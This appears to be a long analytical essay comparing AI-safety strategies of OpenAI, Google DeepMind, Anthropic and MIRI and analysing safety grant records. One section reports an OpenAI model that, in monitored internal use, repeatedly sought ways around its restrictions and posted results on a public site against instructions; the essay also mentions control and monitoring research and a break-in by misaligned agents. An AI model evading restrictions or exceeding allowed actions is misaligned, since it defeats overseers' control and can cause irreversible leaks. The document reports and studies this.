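OpenAI gave no date for its change of mind, but it must have happened by February 2023, when the company published a statement describing the first AGI as a point along a continuum. OpenAI wanted to deploy weaker systems first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also thought progress might become surprisingly fast in the final stages and that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

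### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2. He praised most of the 2025 document but rejected its account of that decision, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). In his view, OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of the caution came from thinking AGI would arrive discontinuously. He also worried that the new account made caution look alarmist, and that anyone who wanted to hold back a future model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

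OpenAI's main example of a belief in discontinuity leading to a decision is the staged release of GPT-2. If Brundage is right, ordinary uncertainty about misuse explains the decision, and the company might have made it whatever kind of takeoff it expected. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defends the staged release on similar grounds. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model at once, but nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Releasing it in stages let the company find out whether its fears were justified while it could still stop. The fears turned out to be unfounded, but that doesn't show it was wrong to check.

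Others doubted that iterative deployment would work as well as OpenAI suggested. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that it works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the document read like "marketing". Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, provided that a company also uses it to work out when to stop.

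### MIRI's reply

MIRI published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* in a series whose pieces speak for their individual authors, not the whole institute. The author thinks OpenAI may well be right that AI will begin to transform the world within a few years, but doesn't see why calling the change continuous should reassure anyone. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, and being predictable doesn't make an upheaval safer. If OpenAI means that the change will be slow, it contradicts its own forecast. The author calls this "doublespeak" and suspects that OpenAI needs to have changed its mind about something because it often makes decisions it would have condemned under its earlier views.

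The forecast is consistent because a continuous takeoff can be very fast, but OpenAI said little about how people would then learn quickly enough.

The author also objects that OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to carry on building, when uncertainty about a technology that might kill everyone is a reason to wait. The reply compares OpenAI's language to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which emphasized what scientists did not yet know. It also uses OpenAI's own statements to challenge the company's position. OpenAI cites its 2022 finding that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in AI-written summaries as an example of a safety method that improves as AI does. But a year after that finding, the company announced that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise AI much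 smarter than they are. And in 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, doubted that measures such as keeping AI on isolated computers would prevent anything except accidental errors.

The MIRI author's last objection is that the plan to have AI solve alignment works only if AI can solve the problem before it can cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where either threshold lies. The author wants OpenAI to stop racing towards superintelligence until it has proved this assumption, and to show that superintelligence will be safe before building it. OpenAI wants to continue until it sees risks it considers unacceptable, so the two sides disagree about the burden of proof.

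### A trial of iterative deployment

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes a case that favours the company's approach. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Once, staff told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got past its restrictions and posted them on a public site. In other cases, each step looked acceptable, but together they amounted to something nobody would have approved.

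OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

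People did learn quickly from failures here, but they learned from a small trial inside the company. Mowshowitz distinguishes this closed form of iterative deployment from public release, and thinks a company can responsibly be much bolder with it because it has better options if something goes wrong. Even this trial included a mistake that nobody could undo. OpenAI soon withdrew the public post, but other people had already used the model's method in their own work. This didn't matter because the method was a harmless way to train a small language model faster. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month, so whatever OpenAI had learned from this model did not prevent a much more serious failure elsewhere in the company.

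### How others divide the work

Google DeepMind's strategy paper defines its terms more exactly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list four assumptions and what follows from each:

- **No human ceiling.** Nothing obvious will keep AI at a human level, so people will need help from AI to supervise the most capable systems.
- **Short timelines are plausible.** Powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so developers need methods that they can quickly add to current ways of training.
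- **Progress may accelerate.** Automated research might start a runaway feedback loop, so AI may have to do some of the safety work.
- **Progress is approximately continuous.** General capabilities will not leap far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually, so researchers can test their approach on one generation of AI after another.

The definition of continuity measures progress against inputs rather than calendar time. Suppose that AI improves modestly with each tenfold increase in research effort, and that automation produces three such increases in a single month. Progress would still count as continuous, but researchers would have only about ten days to study each stage. The definition is a clearer answer to the MIRI author's question about what "continuous" means, but it is not reassuring.

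Because powerful AI may be near, Google DeepMind chose rougher safety methods that will be available sooner over complete solutions. Shah and colleagues accept that some other approaches might provide stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether these would be ready in time. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later and concentrate on AI that can match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

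Their plan against misalignment has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. They then treat the model as an untrusted insider, using monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training failed. This is incremental work, but most of it happens inside an AI company. The plan includes using AI to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure, but it leaves out harms that arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, because preventing these often requires new norms or institutions. A funder interested in gradual disempowerment would find little in the plan to support.

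Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) spreads the company's research across different possibilities for how hard it will be to make AI safe. Anthropic thought AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade. It expected capabilities to improve predictably as developers used more computing power, but warned that large models can differ from smaller ones in sudden and unpredictable ways.

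Anthropic considers three possibilities. If safety is easy, existing methods are nearly good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. If it is hard but achievable, a large research effort could prevent a catastrophe. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic would see its job as proving this and raising the alarm. The company concentrates on the middle case, where it thinks research is likely to make the most difference. It wants better safety methods and better ways to measure whether they work, and the measurements would be useful in all three cases. If the methods kept failing, careful records of the failures in incremental tests could help persuade governments to agree to a halt, which would be a one-shot intervention.

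The hopeless case may look like the easy one until very powerful AI exists. Anthropic therefore promised to act as if it might be in the hopeless case unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

MIRI spent most of its history on technical alignment research, much of it mathematical. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It had always thought that humanity would get one real try, but it changed its mind about which one-shot intervention had the better chance. Its expectation of a decisive event was therefore not enough to predict whether it would focus on technical research or policy.

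### How building AI came to look like safety work

The promise of great benefits gives people who worry about the dangers of AI a reason to found a company that builds it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said it did not expect an "unqualified utopia", but it called both the upside and the downside boundless. It thought the upside was so great that stopping AI forever was neither possible nor desirable, so society and developers would have to work out how to build it well.

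Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this led to founding a company. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says a careful company can publish safety methods that its competitors adopt and attract good staff through responsible practices, which pushes other companies to copy those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

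In its 2023 document, Anthropic also argued on scientific grounds that researchers need access to the most advanced systems, because some dangers may appear only in models close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledged that a company founded for this purpose might also speed up the development of dangerous technology.

Amodei calls a halt to AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Somebody who lost faith in AI's benefits could still support Anthropic if they thought a halt was impossible, because a careful company might then be worth founding even without those benefits. If governments could stop AI, the benefits would become the main reason not to.

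Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a leading company pushes others to move faster as well as more safely. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. According to Mowshowitz, the strategy makes sense only if careful operation can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, which he doubts. If every company's best practices are far from good enough, the faster race could easily do more harm than the safer practices do good.

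### Amodei's warning and the training delay

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way", by which he meant more than the belief that doom is inevitable. He thought some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without enough evidence. He added in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

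Amodei's own essay nevertheless contains much eschatological framing. He describes AI as an inevitable rite of passage that will test humanity as a species. He imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where each civilisation meets its "hardest and final challenge" when it learns to build machines that think. In his account, humanity will either pass the test and build a beautiful society or succumb to slavery and destruction.

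Amodei mostly recommends incremental work. He says developers should train models to follow a set of principles, study what happens inside them, monitor them in use and publish the failures. Governments should begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules if the evidence of danger grows. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which people who talk about a final test look for a single solution. But Amodei kept his legislative proposals modest partly because many people doubt the risks and he feared a backlash, so he may have wanted stronger laws than he proposed.

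At the time, Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it down substantially, because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers must slow down, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

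He doesn't think he should have supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. On this argument, a slowdown is valuable because it gives people time for incremental work.

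On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its files from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work that includes alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

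This is less of a reversal than it looks. In January Amodei had said that stronger evidence of danger might eventually justify much more significant action, and by November he thought that evidence existed. He still opposed a full halt.

### Whether the beliefs drive the strategy

| Source | Vast? | Near? | Abrupt? | Work that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | No date given | Gradual at first, perhaps very fast at the end | Deploying weaker systems and learning from them |
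| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | Begins within a few years | No | Iterative deployment, layers of defence, AI help with alignment |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Plausibly by 2030 | No large jumps relative to inputs, but perhaps very fast | Methods ready at short notice, testing, monitoring, access controls |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Perhaps within a decade | Predictable overall, with some sudden changes | Research for easy and hard cases, and an alarm if safety is impossible |
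| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | Perhaps within one or two years | Smooth but accelerating | Training, interpretability, monitoring, transparency laws |
| MIRI reply, 2025 | Yes, perhaps extinction | "Within a few years" is reasonable | Faster than current trends suggest | An end to the race to superintelligence |

These organisations all expect a vast change, so that expectation can't explain why they disagree about what to do. Almost all of them also think the change may come soon. They differ more over whether people can safely learn from failures and whether anybody could stop AI development. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make money from AI models, and all three have concluded that a careful company should build them. MIRI sells no models and wants nobody to build superintelligence. Commercial interests may have shaped these beliefs, or people may have joined organisations they already agreed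 with.

If a belief drives a strategy, the belief should come first. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT less than three months before publishing its February 2023 statement. This timing slightly favours the view that OpenAI used the belief to justify a commercial choice it had already made, although staff may have held the belief for years before anyone wrote it down. Mowshowitz points out that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a rush of spending on AI and to bring OpenAI money and attention, and these had little to do with whether progress is continuous. Internal emails or minutes from before 2020 would be much better evidence of what the company expected.

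Anthropic's case for existing depends little on how hard it thinks safety is. Its three scenarios range from easy to impossible, but each gives the company a job that involves advanced models. Even if safety is impossible, it would need those models to demonstrate the danger. In *Anthropic*, the software designer Andy Matuschak complains that the 2023 document never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders or staff, all of whom will face pressure to speed up AI. He thinks a promise to resist that pressure needs a much fuller defence. Anthropic did acknowledge that working on AI might bias its forecasts.

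In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing that frontier. If this account is accurate, the company changed its strategy without a matching change in its stated beliefs about risk.

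Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake than statements. Delaying a model gives competitors time to catch up, but outsiders don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to train it. A company short of chips could announce the same delay and call it caution. Moving more than 100 technical staff is harder to explain this way, because they had been making the company's products more capable. MIRI's change of direction was also a sacrifice, since it gave lower priority to the research the institute was best known for.

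In 2023, OpenAI announced that its alignment techniques would not work on superintelligence, set up a team to find better ones, and promised the team 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Citing half a dozen sources, Nolan reports that OpenAI never kept this promise. The team's two leaders left in 2024, and the company dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

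The company's recent statements are similarly hard to interpret. On September 6, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in a post also titled *An Alien Mind*, reported that Pachocki promised OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary, but said it could not solve the problem alone. Two days later, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's claim that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers. Pachocki may sincerely want a slowdown while his company keeps up with its rivals, but a company that wanted to look responsible without slowing down would behave the same way.

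An organisation could make its beliefs easier to test by saying in advance what would change its plans. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. Neither statement specifies an observation that outsiders could check. If a company committed to a fixed limit on pretraining loss, as Pachocki later proposed, an auditor could at least check whether it had kept its word.

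Figures for the staff and computing power given to each project would show whether a company changed its safety work after changing its forecast. AI companies seldom publish these figures, but several charities that fund AI safety publish lists of their grants.

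## What grant records show

A grant costs its funder money, so it's usually better evidence of priorities than a strategy document. Records of AI safety grants are incomplete, but they go back to the years when a few rich people paid for nearly all the work.

### From one institute to a field

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which later became MIRI, originally aimed to build a superhuman AI as soon as it could. Within a few years Yudkowsky decided that such an AI might kill everyone, and the institute turned to the theory of how to make one friendly. The investor Peter Thiel gave it more than a million dollars, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, became another major donor.

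This period fits the hypothesis well. The institute was named after the event it expected, and its donors were paying for a one-shot intervention. But donors had little incremental work to fund instead. In 2005, for example, no language model had dangerous abilities to test for.

Funding became more varied in 2015. The previous October, Elon Musk had told an MIT audience that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In January he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found. That summer the institute divided about $7 million among 37 research teams, out of nearly 300 that applied. MIRI received about $250,000 for theory. Other teams studied how an AI could learn people's preferences by watching them, how it might explain its decisions, how automation would affect the economy, and how to keep weapons under human control. A new policy research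 centre at Oxford and Cambridge got $1.5 million. The programme was mostly incremental despite Musk's apocalyptic language, although expert reviewers helped to choose the projects.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, contributed about $1.2 million to that round. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and $500,000 to MIRI despite serious reservations about the institute's research. In 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy's executive director joined OpenAI's board. This was by far the largest of these early grants, and Open Philanthropy intended it to secure some influence over how an AI developer handled safety.

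Small grants were growing too. EA Funds (2026) counts more than 820 grants by its Long-Term Future Fund since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Such grants can lead to much larger ones. In August 2023 four donors on the funding website Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn (Manifund, *Regranting in 2026*, 2026). Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation that has received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

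### Who pays now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, covers thirteen funders. These are the eight that expect to give the most in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Technical safety, security, policy, field-building |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Biological and computer security, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
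| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advice to major donors, a fund for frontier AI |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Long-term survival, mainly risks from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Whatever its evaluators recommend |
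| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Urgent gaps |

The thirteen funders together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. The true total is somewhat lower because some funders give through others, so some money is counted twice.

The funders' own pages support some of these figures better than others. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. Manifund's higher figure is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. By either figure, AI safety was well under half of Coefficient Giving's total, which Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports as over $1 billion across all causes. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page it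 has since taken down.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November 1. Its programme covers defences against biological and computer attacks, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on the young, and it is planning separate work on the economy. The choice of resilience is notable given how vast a change OpenAI expects. It is also convenient for OpenAI, because better vaccines and safer networks do not require anyone to build AI more slowly.

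Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is less accommodating. Manifund divides his priorities into two groups. The first is to restrict AI through data-centre certificates, speed limits, liability laws, labels, veto committees and off-switches. The second is to set good examples with safety specifications, hardware controls, and AI that assists human intelligence or improves healthcare.

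Some of the restrictions are also incremental rather than one-shot interventions. A liability law helps even if only one country passes it, whereas a speed limit on AI development achieves little if developers elsewhere ignore it. An off-switch could be either. A single data centre benefits from being able to shut down a misbehaving system, but a switch for halting AI worldwide would have to reach nearly every large data centre. Tallinn, who wants AI restricted, has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize, announced by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for the first AI companies to inspect one another's security with independent supervision. This is incremental work because even a single inspection would be useful.

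### A rough count of the large grants

To sort grants by type, one can ask whether half a success would be worth much. If not, the work is one-shot. The rest falls into three groups:

- **Incremental technical work** builds, tests, measures or secures AI systems and other software.
- **Institutions and resilience** covers policy, law, forecasting for the public, journalism and protection against disasters.
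- **Training and field-building** brings people into AI safety or gives them somewhere to work and talk.

The sample has 28 grants. Eight are large Coefficient Giving grants whose sizes are public. These may not be its eight largest. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026, but it has named only a few of them. The other twenty are the Survival and Flourishing Fund's ten largest grants from each of its 2025 and 2026 main rounds, including money that depends on matching donations.

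| | Coefficient Giving (8 grants) | Survival and Flourishing Fund (20 grants) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly one-shot | $0 | $3.1 million (9%) |
| Resolution, a hard case | $160 million (45%) | none |
| Incremental technical work | $148 million (42%) | $8.9 million (25%) |
| Institutions and resilience | $8.4 million (2%) | $12.3 million (35%) |
| Training and field-building | $35.6 million (10%) | $6.0 million (17%) |
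| Purpose unclear | none | $4.8 million (14%) |
| Total | $352 million | $35.2 million |

Coefficient Giving's incremental technical grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI safely even if it may be working against you. Another $68 million over three years goes to Epoch AI for benchmarks and data. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years for RAND to develop better tests for dangerous abilities.

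The field-building money consists of $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and $10 million for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. For institutions, Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and $3.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

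Only two grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund sample are clearly one-shot. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.6 million for MIRI, most of which depended on matching donations. The other grant, in 2026, was $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for an international halt. The fund gave larger grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong ($3.7 million in 2026), and to METR for its evaluations ($2.2 million). Other large grants paid for DNA screening, policy research on China, and journalists who cover AI.

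This fund's share of one-shot work would stay fairly low even if the doubtful cases were counted as one-shot. The records list $3.0 million for Oath Technologies and $1.8 million for the AI Alignment Foundation only as "general support". Counting both as one-shot would raise the share from 9 to about 23 per cent.

Sorting this fund's grants by organisation is crude, because nearly all of them are for general support. Atlas Computing, which received $2.8 million, works on tools for stating precisely what software should do and checking that it does. As with interpretability research, how to classify this work depends on its purpose, which could be to check ordinary programs or to certify a superintelligence.

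The AI Futures Project, which received $2.0 million in 2025, shows that a project's framing can differ from the type of work it does. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. That is as close to an eschatological story as anything in the sample. But the project counts here as institutions and resilience work, because a forecast can help a government prepare even if only half of it proves right.

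### The $160 million question

How one classifies Resolution matters more than how one classifies all the other hard cases combined. Its $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is two and a half times the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and the need for computing power. Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the team behind Timaeus.

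The first reason to call it one-shot is the deadline. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and wants good reasons to expect an aligned outcome before anyone trains a superintelligent system. This resembles Yudkowsky's demand to get alignment right on the first critical try. Resolution objects that AI companies mostly react to faults they have already found, and cannot say when their methods will stop working.

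One of Resolution's goals is to prove an asymptotic guarantee. If developers train two AIs to win debates in front of a human judge, for example, such a guarantee would show that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training and data. Proofs of this kind exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

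Resolution's work could be useful even if it only partly succeeded. It runs a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail", and says any that succeeded would add some confidence. A better understanding of learning could improve how companies train models now, and a partial result in one area might fill a gap in another. For example, researchers might use theory to find when during training a model is easiest to influence, and debate to find which behaviour to encourage. If Resolution found only obstacles, it could warn people that alignment is harder than the companies believe.

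Under a strict reading of the rule, this work counts as incremental technical work, which then makes up about 87 per cent of Coefficient Giving's sample. If work is classified by its purpose instead, 45 per cent of the sample is one-shot. The records don't show which reading is right, but even under the second, more than half of the money goes to testing, control, training and institutions. Testing whether the expectation of a decisive transformation shaped these grants would require comparing them with what the funder would have chosen under a different view of the future.

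### Different evaluators, same applicants

In the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, twelve evaluators worked in three groups, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Each evaluator estimated how much good additional money would do for each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to trust each evaluator. Software turned these judgements into recommended amounts, so readers can compare what each group wanted to fund.

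The Freedom Track, whose members included Mowshowitz, recommended all but $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million. The Main Track recommended nearly all of the $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to prevent people from buying the makings of a dangerous virus. Kasirzadeh, who warns of accumulating harms, was one of the Fairness Track's three members. That track recommended nothing for either organisation and favoured recipients such as the AI & Democracy Foundation and a Cornell laboratory that studies responsible AI.

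This suggests that people with different outlooks back different work, even when they see the same applicants. But the comparison falls well short of an experiment. The groups had different briefs and only three to six members each. Two Main Track members, Soares and Malo Bourgon, help run MIRI and presumably recused themselves when their colleagues discussed it. A group may also have recommended nothing for a project it liked, because further money is worth less to an organisation that another group has already funded.

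The amounts also depended on how much Tallinn trusted each group. The Fairness Track recommended a total of $1.8 million, compared with $14.0 million for the Freedom Track and $15.0 million for the Main Track.

### What Project Tailwind wants built

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start AI safety organisations. The funder is looking for founders who will create research, technologies and institutions, and warns of "critical, basic problems that no one owns". According to Manifund, funding ranges from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for an organisation that is ready to grow.

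The call compares AI with three older industries. Aviation has authorities that certify aircraft and accident investigators. Medicine has regulators for clinical trials and systems for tracking disease. Finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. According to the call, AI had nothing like this until recently.

All of these are incremental, but the older industries had time to learn from disasters. Aviation became safer over decades as investigators studied crashes, and the United States created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks failed. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so it is trying to build the institutions before most of the accidents from which people would normally learn how to design them.

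Tailwind rejects applications unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Like Arbital's imaginary applicant, someone who wanted to study errors in an AI that handles benefit claims would have to explain how the work relates to those risks, but the project wouldn't have to be a pivotal act.

### The critics' reading

Critics of the field object mainly to the assumption that superintelligence should set the agenda, and less to the balance between one-shot and incremental work. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that concerns about superintelligence receive "outsized resources". They take long-term risks seriously, but say that people start by supposing AGI might arrive, end up treating it as a fact that policy has to accommodate, and stop asking what kinds of AI a society wants.

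They also criticise the arithmetic, because a project with even a 1 per cent chance of affecting countless future generations will seem to outweigh any benefit confined to the present, including protection from discrimination. They think this method favours dangers that are easy to model. They also think human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave the world unable to cooperate against existential threats. This path seems to them as plausible as AI misalignment, but it gets much less attention.

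Their main figure for resources is $336 million from Open Philanthropy for "AI safety research focused on alignment", which they take from a 2023 overview on LessWrong. The figure was already old when they published, and it can't show that the funding is outsized without a comparison. *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* (Cummings, 2026) reports that ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have pooled $500 million over five years for AI in the public interest. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, which lends their claim some support. The comparison leaves out other spending on accountability, such as by governments and universities, so the real gap is probably smaller.

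Describing that money as alignment research is less accurate, because much of it in the sample pays for evaluations, forecasting, biosecurity and policy. Large stakes may draw donors to AI safety from other causes, as Loi and colleagues say, without leading them to favour alignment theory over security work.

Loi and colleagues also say that longtermist ethics conveniently avoids risks that threaten companies' profits. Tallinn's support for speed limits and liability laws is hard to reconcile with this claim, as is the funding for PauseAI. But no grant in the sample from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is clearly for stopping AI, so the charge that funders take AI's arrival for granted is stronger against it than against the field as a whole.

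Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the hope of a techno-utopia drives the race to build AGI, both among people who fear AGI and among those who welcome it. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined purposes instead, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

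The early grants give this account some support. The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million of its safety money to OpenAI. But people who want to build AGI and people who want to ban it share this ideology, so it can't explain why they fund opposite things. The origin of an idea also doesn't show whether a grant is wise. DNA screening protects people from a deliberate epidemic whatever its donor thinks about utopia, and Redwood and METR test systems that companies have already built.

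Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the field's culture in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), published in the journal First Monday alongside Gebru and Torres's article. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these form a community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might learn about AI risk on a forum, take a job its readers recommend, and then publish research for the same readers.

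Grant-making can be similarly circular, with applicants or recipients also helping to decide who gets funded. MIRI had applied for a grant, and some of its leaders evaluated grants in 2025. Lightcone Commons has Yudkowsky, Soares and Mowshowitz among its fifteen evaluators. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot, which trains people and now also gives them small grants, more than 1,270 by November 2026.

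Specialists in other fields also train their successors and judge one another's proposals, and this doesn't make their findings false. The Fairness Track shows that one funder has paid outsiders and critics to help choose grants, although it gave them little of the money. Still, the study points to an effect that sorting grants by subject would miss, which is that money for field-building can influence which projects people propose for years afterwards. It accounts for 10 and 17 per cent of the two samples.

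### Where the records run out

Published grant lists leave out the proposals that funders turned down. A funder that received fifty plans for a worldwide halt and rejected them all would look the same as one that received none. Rejected proposals can far outnumber funded ones. In 2026, one programme that Manifund hosts gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Coefficient Giving says it will keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is a rare partial exception, since it lists what the evaluators would have funded with more money.

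Some funded proposals are missing from grant records as well. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its grants to Resolution and Redwood and the one for Tsimerman's institute, so anyone who relied on it would have missed $240 million of the sample. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an announcement of a new public database, says that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000.

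Funding totals reported by recipients help a little. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, appears in the sample with $0.9 million, but *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports more than thirty times that amount in combined commitments from several funders for 2025.

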